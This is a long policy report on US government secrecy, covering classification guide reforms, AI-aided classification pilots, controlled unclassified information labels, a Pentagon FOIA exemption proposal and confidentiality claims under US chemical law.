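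The Federation of American Scientists was more hopeful. From 2014 to 2016, after the first review, agencies reported the fewest original classification decisions on record. The Federation took this as a sign that agencies do have some reasons to limit secrecy, such as saving money, sharing information more easily and obeying an order from above. But the counts are unreliable. Even if the fall was real, the reviews may not have caused it, since original decisions had already dropped by 42 percent in fiscal 2012.

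The Office of the Director of National Intelligence tried in 2008 and again in 2015 to write a single classification guide for all the intelligence agencies. It failed both times because the agencies used different levels and methods of protection, and it settled for a common guide to budget and financial matters.

The Pentagon's AI office concluded that a single AI classification guide for the whole department was not feasible, because the technology changed too quickly and the projects varied too much. It recommended department-wide principles instead, with detailed rules in each program's guide. This approach is reasonable, but two programs could treat the same kind of fact differently.

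### One guide in place of 65

The most promising reform of classification guides took place at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and makes maps for the military and intelligence services. The agency had 65 guides, many inherited from the agencies that merged to form it, and its officials could hardly classify or declassify anything correctly. Defense One (2023) quoted a report that found the instructions "conflicting, vague, or subjective" and said that most of the guides had been written to stop information from getting out.

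The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency merged its 65 classification guides into one within five months and published it in July 2017. An agency briefing listed a "line item reduction" of 2,525, mostly to remove redundancy. Staff can search the guide online by keyword and suggest changes through the same tool. The agency publishes new decisions as soon as officials approve them, and can change an entry in weeks or months rather than the years it used to take.

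The agency also began to record, for each classified entry, why the information is valuable, what damage disclosure could do and, where possible, how to discuss the subject without using classified information. For example, if the name of the satellite that photographed a flooded town is classified, the agency could use the entry to advise analysts to write only that "imagery shows" the flood, so that a relief organization could read the report.

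By June 2017 the agency had written such explanations for 292 entries, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This went well beyond a regulation published in the Federal Register (1995), which required only that an official be able to justify a decision in writing if someone challenged it or demanded access. Mark Bradley, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office, thought the unclassified wording alone could "move the needle" on overclassification.

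The National Security Agency has since begun something similar. It planned to combine 150 guides and 3,500 original decisions into four guides by 2024, and it is writing a statement of damage for every classified entry. To write these statements, its specialists had to settle cases where the existing level was too high or too low.

None of this has been proven to reduce the amount of classified information. The Department of Defense credited the merged guide with reducing overclassification but gave no before-and-after figures. A clear guide can also require too much classification. Still, an official who has to describe the damage in writing is more likely to notice when there isn't any, and this reform changed what derivative classifiers see each time they mark a document.

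### Rules without enforcement

Other limits have existed for years but seem to have little effect. Under the 2009 order, agencies can reprimand, suspend or dismiss people who improperly classify information. But Goitein told the Senate in 2023 that nobody had ever faced serious consequences for doing so. Agencies had no mechanism to identify the employees and contractors who overclassified.

Training is also patchy. Of the five agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office inspected in fiscal 2024, four could not prove that all their original classifiers had taken the required annual course. Only one of the five actively cut off access to classified systems for people who had missed their training. One agency's course for derivative classifiers left out some material on what the order forbids. At another, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed knew the agency had a classification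 guide. Most of these agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets, so their failings may not be typical of the Pentagon or the CIA.

The rule against classifying information when there is "significant doubt" is hard to test, because an official who feels no doubt never has to apply it. Clinton's 1995 order included the rule, George W. Bush removed it in 2003, and Obama restored it in 2009. According to ISOO, original classification decisions rose from 260,678 in fiscal 2001 to 351,150 in fiscal 2004. Removing the rule may have contributed, but the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which began in those years, probably explain far more of the rise.

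Staff can formally challenge a classification, but they rarely do. In fiscal 2017 they filed 721 challenges, about one for every 68,000 derivative classification decisions.

### The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010

Congress tried to strengthen these rules in 2010 with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which grew out of a bill by Representative Jane Harman that the House passed in February 2009. The original bill dealt only with the Department of Homeland Security and required it to write unclassified versions of intelligence reports for people such as police chiefs and firefighters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Harman complained that local police could not readily get the information they needed to stop an attack.

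The final Act was broader and required inspectors general across the government to evaluate how their agencies classified information. But it didn't define overclassification, as the blog Unredacted pointed out. The blog also argued that the Act didn't address the larger problem, which was that too many documents meet the official standard for classification but don't need to be secret.

In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed 161 classified documents from five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common problem was citing "multiple sources" for the classification without listing them. This omission makes it harder to find out why a document is secret, but the secrecy may be justified. And if a classification guide needlessly makes a fact Secret, an inspector who uses the guide as the standard will record no error.

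The 34 percent therefore mostly measures poor paperwork. To find needless secrecy, inspectors would have to ask whether the guide itself was right, which usually means asking the agency that wrote it.

### Making people give reasons

The Brennan Center for Justice published the most detailed plan for enforcing the existing rules. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, Goitein and Shapiro (2011) argued that new standards would achieve little while people ignored the existing ones. They proposed changing the consequences for the individual who marks a document.

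Anyone who classified a document would fill in a short electronic form explaining why. Inspectors general would spot-audit individual classifiers and re-audit those with a serious tendency to overclassify. Repeated bad results would bring escalating penalties for the classifier, the managers and the agency. To balance this, people would face no punishment for failing to classify information whose status was ambiguous. Staff could challenge classifications anonymously and receive a small cash award if they won. Agencies would also have to spend at least 8 percent of their classification budgets on training.

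The forms would add relatively little to the cost of classification. If each of the 49 million derivative decisions in 2017 had taken one extra minute, the added work would have occupied about 400 people full-time for a year, in a system that cost $18.39 billion. The training requirement looks harder to defend. Eight percent of that sum is nearly $1.5 billion, more than 14 times what agencies spent on declassification that year, and there is little evidence that training changes much.

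The audits are the most important and most difficult part. An auditor would have to second-guess specialists about what an adversary could do with a detail, and might check only the markings instead. Penalties could also make people hesitate to classify real secrets. Goitein and Shapiro recognized that the plan needed testing and suggested a pilot at one or more agencies, which the President could order without Congress.

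No agency appears to have tried the whole plan. The explanations in the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's guide resemble the plan's written reasons, but they cover only its entries, and nobody has to write one for each document. Goitein testified in 2023 that agencies still could not identify people who overclassified, which suggests that the audits of individuals never happened.

Two months after that testimony, nine senators from both parties proposed putting some of these ideas into law. The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023* (2023) would have required all classifiers to give a name, but only original classifiers to write a detailed justification. Derivative classifiers would just have had to note the basis for the marking, which was sensible because there are many more derivative decisions.

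The bill would also have revived the Moynihan Commission's balancing test, written the significant-doubt rule into law, and allowed at most two levels of classification. It would have required the President to publish the proposed categories of secret information and invite comments before adopting them. The bill went to the Senate intelligence committee but did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

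### Software that marks documents

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of artificial intelligence in classification, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (dlawrence, 2026). His memo gave the Pentagon six months to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on the rollout in late November.

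If the trial succeeds, ACME is supposed to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for every original classification decision in the department. That sounds like a searchable master guide, similar to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's but far larger. But the memo also called for an "automated security classification capability", which sounds more like software that chooses the marking. The difference matters because a reference tool leaves a person to decide whether the entry fits the document.

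There is a good case for trying either. In a notice to companies in August, officials said that hundreds of original classifiers were using outdated software, resulting in high error rates and frequent overclassification. The department also had a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Software could apply the same rule to the same fact every time, which people working from conflicting guides cannot do. The merged geospatial guide was partly meant to prepare for this, according to the National Archives' *PIDB Executive Session held on October 16, 2024* (2024). Members of the Public Interest Declassification Board discussed a briefing on ACME in November (brogers 2026, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*).

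If ACME follows existing guides, it will consistently repeat their mistakes, and eight of the nine guides that inspectors examined in fiscal 2024 were deficient. Many guides are also not ready for software to use, since only 202 of the Pentagon's 1,591 electronic guides were machine-readable in 2022.

Training a model on documents that people have already marked would carry a different risk, because officials have not always marked documents as security required. A model trained on diplomatic cables like the one about the Dagestan wedding could learn to mark descriptions of local customs Confidential. If its developers then tested how often it agreed with human classifiers, each needless marking it copied would improve its score. The Pentagon has not said which AI models it will use, so it is too early to know whether ACME has this problem.

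A fairer test would use documents that reviewers from several agencies had marked without seeing the original classification, and would count needless secrecy as an error along with missed secrets. It would cost more than comparing the software's markings with the old ones. But without something like it, the Pentagon could make classification faster and more uniform and still not know whether it was classifying too much.

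Software could also underclassify information. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought automation could reduce misclassification but warned that it might also let mistakes through faster. The software could accidentally release a sensitive detail, or many individually harmless ones that an adversary could piece together. Officials therefore have a security reason to set it cautiously, in addition to the usual personal ones.

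The records such a system could keep might be its most useful feature. If it logged who accepted each marking and which guide entry they relied on, an inspector general could find the people and entries responsible for the most doubtful classifications. Agencies have never had that information, and it would make the spot audits that Goitein and Shapiro proposed much cheaper.

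## Control labels for unclassified government information

Limits on classification matter less if officials can keep a document from the public without classifying it. For decades agencies have stamped unclassified papers with labels such as "For Official Use Only" to restrict who sees them. Some of the labeled information does need protection, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's records of which laboratories hold dangerous germs. But each agency made up its own labels, usually without the limits that presidential orders place on classification.

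### Labels that almost anyone could apply

Some of the labels long predate the September 2001 attacks. The Justice Department's rules for "Limited Official Use" date from 1982. After the attacks, the Bush administration told agencies to consider withholding "sensitive but unclassified" information whenever they had a sound legal basis. This reversed the Clinton administration's presumption of disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*. The new Department of Homeland Security soon had several labels of its own.

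In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found 56 control labels for unclassified information in use at 26 agencies, including 16 at a single agency. In 2009 a presidential task force printed a partial list, in which the Federation of American Scientists counted 117 labels and Columbia Journalism Review's *Not Quite Classified* (2009) counted 107. The GAO and the task force covered different agencies, so these counts don't show that the number of labels doubled in three years.

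GAO's *Information Sharing* also recorded who could apply each label:

| Agency | Label | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | For Official Use Only | Any employee or contractor |
| FBI | For Official Use Only | Any employee or contractor |
| State Department | Sensitive But Unclassified | All personnel |
| Treasury | Limited Official Use | Any employee |
| Internal Revenue Service | Limited Official Use | Only the Commissioner |
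| Housing and Urban Development | For Official Use Only | Not specified |

The Internal Revenue Service is part of the Treasury, so the same label on two Treasury documents could mean very different things. The housing department had a label but did not define it. None of these six agencies systematically reviewed how people used the labels.

The National Security Archive's *Pseudo-Secrets* (2006) examined 28 policies on information that agencies considered sensitive for security reasons. None included a way to challenge a label. Only the Agriculture Department's policy set an expiry date, at most ten years away, and only seven policies warned staff against using labels to hide embarrassing or illegal conduct. The executive order on classified information had rules on all these points, even if agencies often ignored them.

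The Energy and Defense departments let staff apply labels without training and didn't check the results, according to GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006). In 2005 the Energy Department withheld a document with new cost and time estimates for cleaning up radioactive waste at Hanford, in Washington State, a project with a long history of overruns. The department had marked it "Business Sensitive", a label that did not exist in its own rules.

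GAO auditors wanted Defense Department staff to write on each document which exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would justify withholding it. The department objected that someone might choose the wrong exemption and others would copy the mistake into later documents. This is a real danger, as it is in derivative classification. But GAO thought that naming an exemption would make staff consider whether one applied, and that FOIA specialists could correct errors before the department refused a request.

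A label on its own has never been a legal ground for refusing a FOIA request. It still delays release, because people outside the government have to make a request and wait. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a private watchdog group, asked in March 2013 for a Pentagon audit marked "For Official Use Only". It received the audit 15 months later with general cost figures blacked out as commercially sensitive. The summary still showed one of them, a $60.5 million total for spare parts, which the Pentagon had forgotten to black out.

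### One register in place of many labels

In May 2008 President Bush introduced a single term, controlled unclassified information (CUI), for sensitive information about terrorism. President Obama's task force recommended using the term for all sensitive unclassified information, and he adopted the recommendation in November 2010 with Executive Order 13556. The order requires a control label to have a basis in a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. The National Archives keeps a public register of the categories that qualify.

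The order also states that a CUI label "shall not have a bearing" on decisions under disclosure laws, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department's proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026) points out. An agency that wants to refuse a FOIA request still has to find an exemption that applies.

Agencies were slow to make the change. The National Archives issued detailed regulations only in 2016. The regulations require training and let people who hold the information challenge a label, which the old policies did not, but they set no general expiry date. In 2011, the Pentagon had proposed a rule for its contractors that would have kept the old labels in force. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Tightens Grip on Unclassified Information*, the rule would also have required contractors to protect any unclassified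 information that nobody had specifically approved for release.

The register holds dozens of categories, including water assessments, campaign funds and agencies' answers to congressional oversight inquiries, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*. The reform gave agencies a common label and a legal test, but it probably did much less to reduce the amount of information they control. Hundreds of laws and regulations touch on confidentiality, and an agency needs only one that permits control.

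### Weapons tests the public could not read

The most revealing dispute over the new label concerns the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983, after reports that soldiers in Vietnam had died with jammed rifles. It checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports on them every year.

In January 2022 the office published its annual report in two versions for the first time. The full version carried the CUI label and was open only to Congress and government personnel. The office's acting head had explained that some unclassified details "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", as Breaking Defense (2022) reported. According to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2022), the military services whose weapons were being tested, rather than the office, decided which details to remove.

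POGO obtained the full version and posted it online. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon restricted known info about F-35 in controversial 'controlled' tester report* (2022) compared it with the public version. The public version acknowledged cuts in its sections on 22 weapons programs, but the full version had controlled passages on 58. In the section on the F-35 fighter, the cuts included the number of unresolved defects, how often the aircraft were available to fly, and an engine shortage that officials had already discussed in congressional hearings. The cuts also included the list of weapons the plane could carry, which anyone could find with a web search.

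In DOT&E's *Service Comments*, the Navy defended the two versions as a way to keep critical unclassified information from adversaries, which is a sensible aim for some test results. POGO analyst Dan Grazier agreed that the Pentagon should protect the plane's radar signature and the details of its cybersecurity weaknesses, but he found nothing of that kind among the cuts. The comparison covers only one aircraft, so the cuts in other sections may have been easier to justify.

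The Pentagon dropped the two-version system after the criticism, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The law now requires an annual report that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". But on July 30, 2026, the testing office removed the links to 25 years of its reports from its website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine harmless details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". That month, it also blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 as CUI.

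The worry about AI is a newer form of an old argument for classifying compilations, more plausible now that software can search thousands of pages in minutes. But it is a weak reason for hiding these particular reports, since any serious adversary has had years to copy them. POGO found that anyone who knew the addresses could still reach the reports on the same website in mid-August, so removing the links mainly inconvenienced casual readers.

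### The Pentagon's 2026 proposal

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress to exempt some controlled unclassified information (CUI) from FOIA. Under the department's published text, the defense secretary could withhold CUI if its release would reveal vulnerabilities in defense operations or programs that would probably cause significant disruption or damage if exploited. The secretary would also have to find that the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh the harm to the department. Each decision would be in writing, and anyone could request the reasons. State and local governments could not release the information either, regardless of their own laws.

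The Defense Department argues that a single rule would be simpler than the current mixture and would make decisions more consistent. It has wanted something like this since 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* that agencies had been applying an exemption for personnel matters too broadly, using it to withhold things like the location of stored explosives. Congress soon restored protection for information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but the department kept asking for more, especially for military tactics and rules of engagement.

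The need to protect military tactics is probably the best argument for a new exemption. An enemy could learn from a tactics manual, but classifying it could make it hard to use, because thousands of soldiers without high clearances may need to read it. Yet when the department made its case in 2021, it gave no example of harmful information it had been forced to release since the ruling, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon renews effort to withhold more unclassified records* (2021).

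About 40 organizations, including the Brennan Center, the Knight Institute and the National Security Archive, signed a letter against the 2026 proposal. They argued that FOIA already protects classified information, privacy and internal deliberations, and that the secretary would have an obvious motive to avoid embarrassment. Harper warned in *Pentagon tries to hide its unclassified records* that the military could hide hundreds of millions of records "potentially forever".

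Harper overstated the proposal in describing it as covering all CUI, because the text requires a vulnerability and a likely harm. But these limits are weaker than they appear, because the secretary would judge the balance of interests and could also designate information as CUI. Executive Order 13556 requires a basis in law for that label, and the new statute might supply one. The text sets no expiry date and, unlike the classification order, does not forbid using the power to conceal mistakes.

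The main difficulty is the word "vulnerabilities". An aircraft that is often grounded or has hundreds of known defects is vulnerable in an ordinary sense, so much of what the Pentagon cut from the F-35 report in 2022 might qualify. But Congress and taxpayers need that information to judge whether the plane works.

Congress has turned down similar requests many times. The Pentagon came closest in 2016, when a Senate committee put a version in its defense bill, but negotiators later removed it. This year the proposal arrived three weeks after the House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on June 4. The full House passed the bill 216 to 212 in July, while a motion to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed, according to POGO (2026). A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and has a section on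 the availability of the testing office's annual reports. The FOIA exemption had not become law by then.

### Does secrecy move from one label to another?

Critics have long suspected that officials who can't classify something will find another way to withhold it. Edgar (2004), in *Statement Submitted by ACLU Legislative Counsel Timothy H. Edgar at a Hearing*, warned that new labels might only replace "one unwieldy secrecy regime with another". Government Technology reported that Representative Jane Harman called the labels "pseudo-classification". If the critics are right, a fall in classification could overstate how much more the public gets to see.

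The idea that officials substitute control labels for classification doesn't fit the years after 2001 very well. Agencies added labels, but they also made more original classification decisions, which substitution should have reduced. Fear of another attack is a simpler explanation for both increases.

The *Milner* ruling is better evidence because it removed one means of withholding information, and the Pentagon then spent years asking for a replacement. But there is little sign that officials classified the affected information instead. Original classification decisions fell sharply in the next fiscal year, although those counts are unreliable and would not include anything that staff classified derivatively under existing guides.

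Agencies can also move from control labels to classification, which is stricter. In 2024, two years after the dispute over the controlled F-35 report, the Pentagon classified its entire report on the plane's combat testing. In the Deccan Herald, Tom Christie, a former head of the testing office, called this unusual because such reports used to be mostly unclassified with a secret annex. Officials may have wanted to avoid another argument over CUI, or the report may have contained more sensitive results. The coalition opposing the 2026 exemption notes in its letter that the government can already classify information whose release would endanger national defense.

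Researchers could test whether limits on classification lead officials to mark documents as controlled unclassified information (CUI) instead. They could choose a particular limit, such as the cancellation of a classification guide, sample documents on the same subject from before and after, and compare them with documents from an office that kept its guide. If the share of classified documents fell and the share marked CUI rose by about as much, officials were probably switching labels. Nobody appears to have done this, and there is no government-wide count of CUI markings to start from. Cuts in the number of officials who may classify don't help much, because many of the officials who lost that power weren't using it.

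Even a proven shift from classification to CUI would not always be a failure. If a Confidential report becomes CUI, a police chief without a clearance may be able to read it, and a judge reviewing a FOIA refusal no longer has to weigh a claim that it is properly classified. The Pentagon's proposal would remove much of the advantage in FOIA cases.

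## Company secrecy claims in US chemical regulation

Government officials decide what to classify and which control labels to apply, but under US chemical law the company that files a document makes the first decision about what to keep from the public. AI developers now do much the same when they redact reports under transparency laws. The main chemical law is the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals but leaves pesticides, food, drugs and cosmetics to other laws. For 40 years a company could keep most of a filing secret just by marking it confidential. In 2016 Congress began to require reasons, reviews and expiry dates, which allows a comparison of the rules before and after.

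### Forty years of claims that few people checked

A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before production starts. The notice identifies the chemical and describes its production method, quantity and uses, along with any safety tests the company has. The company can claim parts of the notice as confidential business information (CBI), which is information it gives the regulator but wants kept from the public, usually as a trade secret.

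Before 2016, a company usually didn't have to justify a confidentiality claim when filing it, and claims never expired. EPA generally had to honor a claim unless the company withdrew it, another law or a court required disclosure, or EPA's lawyers ruled against it. EPA officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential (*Chemical Regulation*, 2005). A notice counted even if only one line, such as the planned output, was marked confidential, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the filed information companies withheld.

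The EPA's inventory of chemicals in US commerce listed more than 84,000 chemicals in 2010, and the agency could not publicly identify nearly 17,000 of them. Secrecy was far more common among newer chemicals. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organization, found that companies had claimed confidentiality for nearly two-thirds of the chemicals added since 1979 (*Off the Books II*).

Safety information can be almost useless if the public can't tell which chemical it describes. Companies must tell EPA when they learn that a chemical may present a substantial risk. In reports filed in fiscal 2006 through 2009, companies kept secret the names of more than 40 percent of the chemicals, according to EPA figures cited by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group.

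The problem became very visible during the 2010 BP oil spill, when hundreds of thousands of gallons of a dispersant called Corexit went into the Gulf of Mexico. Oil companies and federal agencies at first told journalists and citizens that they had no right to know its ingredients, because the manufacturer, Nalco, had claimed them as confidential. EPA eventually sided with disclosure, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Outs 150 Chemicals Claiming Trade Secret Status Under TSCA* (2011).

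State governments generally had no access either. Illinois regulators got access for a study, with the cooperation of EPA and chemical companies, and the toxicity data helped them decide which substances to include in emergency plans. They also found companies that had apparently given EPA information but failed to give it to the state as required. But EPA told the auditors that states had not asked for such data very aggressively, so demand may have been weaker than the Illinois results suggest.

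### What happened when EPA challenged a claim

EPA had to challenge claims one at a time, and it said it lacked the staff to challenge many. It challenged about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. EPA picked claims that looked both doubtful and important, mostly in safety studies of chemicals already on the market, so they were not typical. Some companies may also have decided that a real but minor secret wasn't worth defending. Still, a company that withdrew a claim as soon as EPA asked for reasons probably had little to protect.

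A 1992 EPA study found that inappropriate secrecy claims were an extensive problem. The agency then planned to have senior executives certify claims and to make companies reassert them later, but it never carried out most of the plan. In 2005, industry representatives told GAO that they had no objection in principle to reasserting claims, as long as they didn't have to do so until at least five years after the original filing. Congress did not impose a reassertion requirement until 2016.

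EPA tried a larger review in 2010, setting out to review more than 22,000 existing cases (EPA's *Basic Information on Effort to Review Claims of Confidential Business Information (CBI)*). It said it would generally refuse to keep a chemical's name secret in a health and safety study (EPA's *Policy Changes To Ensure CBI Is Claimed Only for Appropriate Information*). It also asked companies to recheck their old claims. More than 35 agreed, according to PCI Magazine's *EPA Releases Formerly Confidential Chemical Information*.

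In March 2011 the EPA released 42 health and safety studies with the chemicals' names restored. At least 11 came from DuPont, which had agreed to most of those releases after reviewing its own secrecy claims (Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's right-to-know effort declassifies the chemicals in 42 health and safety studies* (2011)).

By 2014 EPA had reviewed more than 24,000 cases and had moved 643 names to the public inventory since 2009, according to an agency update quoted by EWG. Those names were less than 4 percent of the nearly 17,000 that had been hidden. Dividing 643 by the number of cases would be misleading, because EPA had selected cases that might contain a safety study, and several cases can involve the same chemical.

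### Reasons, reviews and expiry dates

The 2016 amendments, named after Senator Frank Lautenberg, moved much of the work from EPA to the companies. A company must now justify most claims when it files them. It must state that it has kept the information secret, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably substantially harm its competitive position, and that competitors could not readily work it out by analyzing the product.

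EPA then has 90 days to rule on every claim that hides the name of a chemical already on the market. It must also rule on a representative sample of at least a quarter of the other reviewable claims. If it denies a claim, it must give written reasons, and the company can appeal to a federal district court, as EPA explains in its guidance. Protection lasts ten years unless the company requests an extension and EPA approves it.

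A company that develops a paint additive can keep the additive's name secret without giving reasons until it first offers the product for sale. After that, it must justify the secrecy, and EPA must review the claim. The protection ends ten years after the first approved claim for that name unless someone renews it. If another company files a claim for the same chemical in year eight, the ten-year period does not restart.

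The additive's production volume, however, can stay secret indefinitely without explanation. The same is true of manufacturing processes, sales information, customer and supplier names, and the full composition of mixtures, according to EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration*. These exemptions cover the information competitors would most like to have, most of which matters less to someone worried about a chemical's safety. Production volume does matter for safety, because it helps show how many people might be exposed.

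Congress also gave more people access to confidential filings. State, local and tribal governments can obtain the information to administer or enforce a law if they have an agreement with EPA to protect the information. Doctors and nurses can get it to treat a patient after signing a confidentiality agreement, and in an emergency they and first responders can get it before doing the paperwork. GAO had recommended similar access for states in 2005, and the chemical companies accepted the idea at the time, as long as the states had adequate safeguards.

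The ten-year limit covers only claims made after the amendments passed, so it leaves out four decades of older filings. Congress dealt separately with the hidden names on the inventory, requiring companies to justify secrecy for chemicals still in use and EPA to review all of those claims.

### What the new reviews found

| Cases received up to | Approved in full | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 523 | 5 |
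| 2020 | 882 | 602 |
| Late 2024 | 6,333 | 2,846 |
| April 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 |

The first row comes from National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* and the others from successive versions of EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. In August 2021 EPA began counting each chemical in a joint filing as a separate case, which somewhat inflates the counts in the later rows.

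At first EPA approved almost all company secrecy claims at least in part. It did so in 97.8 percent of the 667 decisions it had published by December 2019, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* (2020). The group called EPA's published explanations "exceedingly vague". It also objected that EPA had let companies hide the names of chemicals on the market in several substantial-risk reports, where the law allows very few exceptions to disclosure.

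Denials then rose from 5 to 602 in little more than a year. EPA may have applied the rules more strictly or reached a batch of badly prepared claims. It is very unlikely that companies' secrets lost their value that quickly.

By April 2025 EPA had made 10,693 final decisions on companies' secrecy claims. It denied at least some claims in 39 percent of them, including 1,168 decisions in which it approved others. Companies had withdrawn all their claims in another 573 cases, 430 of which were already in EPA's 2020 count.

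The 39 percent figure is better evidence than most figures on government overclassification. The appeals panel for classified documents reviews only the refusals that someone contests, whereas EPA must review all claims to keep the names of chemicals on the market secret and a representative sample of many other claims. But the figure doesn't show how many claims hid something harmless, because a company can lose by justifying its claim badly, and a partial denial may concern only a minor detail.

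In October 2021, as part of the inventory review, EPA published 377 chemical names that had been on the confidential list. EPA noted that at least one manufacturer had already reported each of them without asking for secrecy, in some cases as early as 2012, so the government had been protecting names that part of the industry did not regard as secret. EPA released another 579 names in 2023 and 1,109 in 2024, according to its *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory*. The total of 2,065 is more than three times the number from the voluntary effort before 2014.

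It is less clear whether the new rules discourage companies from making weak claims. A company official has to certify each claim, but a company risks little by making an honest claim with poor reasons. It spends some time writing the claim, and if EPA rejects it, the company loses only protection it had no right to. Claims for information other than names also have up to a three-in-four chance of never being reviewed. A fall from the old 95 percent in the share of new-chemical notices with confidential information would suggest deterrence, but EPA's review statistics don't include that share.

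### Missed deadlines

EPA has struggled to keep up with the reviews. Its April 2025 statistics list 17,364 cases as still under review, but their totals for cases received (25,027) and finished (17,507) imply that only 7,520 remained. Even 7,520 cases would take nearly four years to clear at the average pace since 2016, and new cases were arriving faster than EPA finished old ones.

EPA was supposed to finish the inventory review in February 2024 but extended the deadline twice, by a year each time, to February 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *EPA Further Extends Review Period for CBI Claims*). The review covered 4,805 chemicals, according to *EPA's Ongoing Review of CBI Claims* by APA Engineering, a compliance firm. In 2024 EPA completed initial reviews for 1,395 chemicals, but because of computer faults it sent companies final decisions on only 254.

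EPA's inspector general had warned about this kind of problem. In 2020 the office found the agency had missed a major deadline under the Act and risked missing more because it had not planned its staffing (EPA Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Planning Risks EPA's Ability to Meet Toxic Substances Control Act* (2020)). In 2023 it reported that the division reviewing new chemicals could not be sure its process worked as intended to protect health and the environment (EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023)).

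The secure computer systems that hold companies' confidential data were part of the trouble. They were "often inaccessible", and until September 2021 they could not properly track changes staff made to review records, according to AgencyIQ's *EPA OIG chides EPA for consistency and transparency in decisions*. Protecting trade secrets therefore made it harder for EPA's own staff to judge whether chemicals were safe. In a later report, the inspector general said staffing in EPA's chemical safety office had not kept pace with its added workload, according to the National Law Review.

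In June 2026 the law firm Beveridge & Diamond judged that EPA was falling further behind its deadlines under the Act as a whole (*TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). EPA's authority to charge companies fees for chemical reviews was also about to expire, but Congress extended it in a spending law signed on September 2 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

### The first claims to expire

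The first ten-year claims reached their limit on June 22, 2026. EPA has to warn companies at least 60 days ahead, and a company that wants more time must apply at least 30 days before the claim expires. If the company doesn't apply, EPA may publish the information without further notice.

EPA's first list contained 294 filings with secrecy claims due to expire by the end of July. *EPA Releases List of Expiring CBI Claims under TSCA* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated this to more than 3,000 filings a year. The list covered 40 days, so the figure is closer to 2,700, and expirations will be uneven. Many claims for chemical names will expire together in 2028, ten years after companies filed to keep those names on the confidential inventory.

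The rule has an advantage over automatic declassification, under which agencies have to review old files before releasing them. If a company no longer cares about a secret, it can do nothing and the claim lapses, so EPA needs to spend time only on the claims that companies still want to keep.

But EPA must review every extension request, not just a quarter of them, and the information stays secret until EPA finishes, even if the review is late (EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026)). Given the existing backlog, some claims could easily outlast their ten-year terms. EPA has also made renewal fairly easy by letting companies ask it to rely on the reasons in their original filings, except when the information is a chemical's name. Reasons written in 2016 may show that the information was valuable then, but not whether competitors have since worked it out.

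It is too early to tell how many companies will ask for another ten years and how many requests EPA will refuse.

### Testing the industry's case

Companies' main argument for confidentiality is that competitors read public filings. A firm may spend years finding a molecule that makes paint dry faster, and a rival that learns its name can start copying it without paying for the research. A patent would offer some protection, but the company would have to publish the invention, and the patent would eventually expire. EPA can later release a formula it wrongly withheld, but a wrongful release does permanent damage because the formula can't be made secret again.

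EPA's results partly support this argument. Even when companies had to give reasons for their claims, the agency fully approved about 61 percent of the cases it decided. The argument is much weaker for names that another manufacturer had openly reported, or for claims that companies dropped as soon as EPA asked about them.

Whether to disclose chemical names is a harder question for safety studies. Industry lawyers writing for the Bureau of National Affairs (2012) argued that EPA should reconsider its policy of disclosing the names in these studies, because they can be genuine trade secrets. A strict disclosure rule could also discourage testing, since a company that tests its product might have to reveal a name it could otherwise keep secret. This matters because the Act did not require companies to test new chemicals before submitting them, and few did so voluntarily. But people who work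 with a chemical or live near a factory can't do much with a study that doesn't name the substance.

Under a partial compromise in the 2016 amendments, when EPA lets a company hide a chemical's name, it gives the chemical a unique identifier and publishes it with a generic name that describes the substance less precisely. Researchers can then see that two filings concern the same chemical and combine the findings, but this doesn't help a worker find out whether a particular drum contains it.

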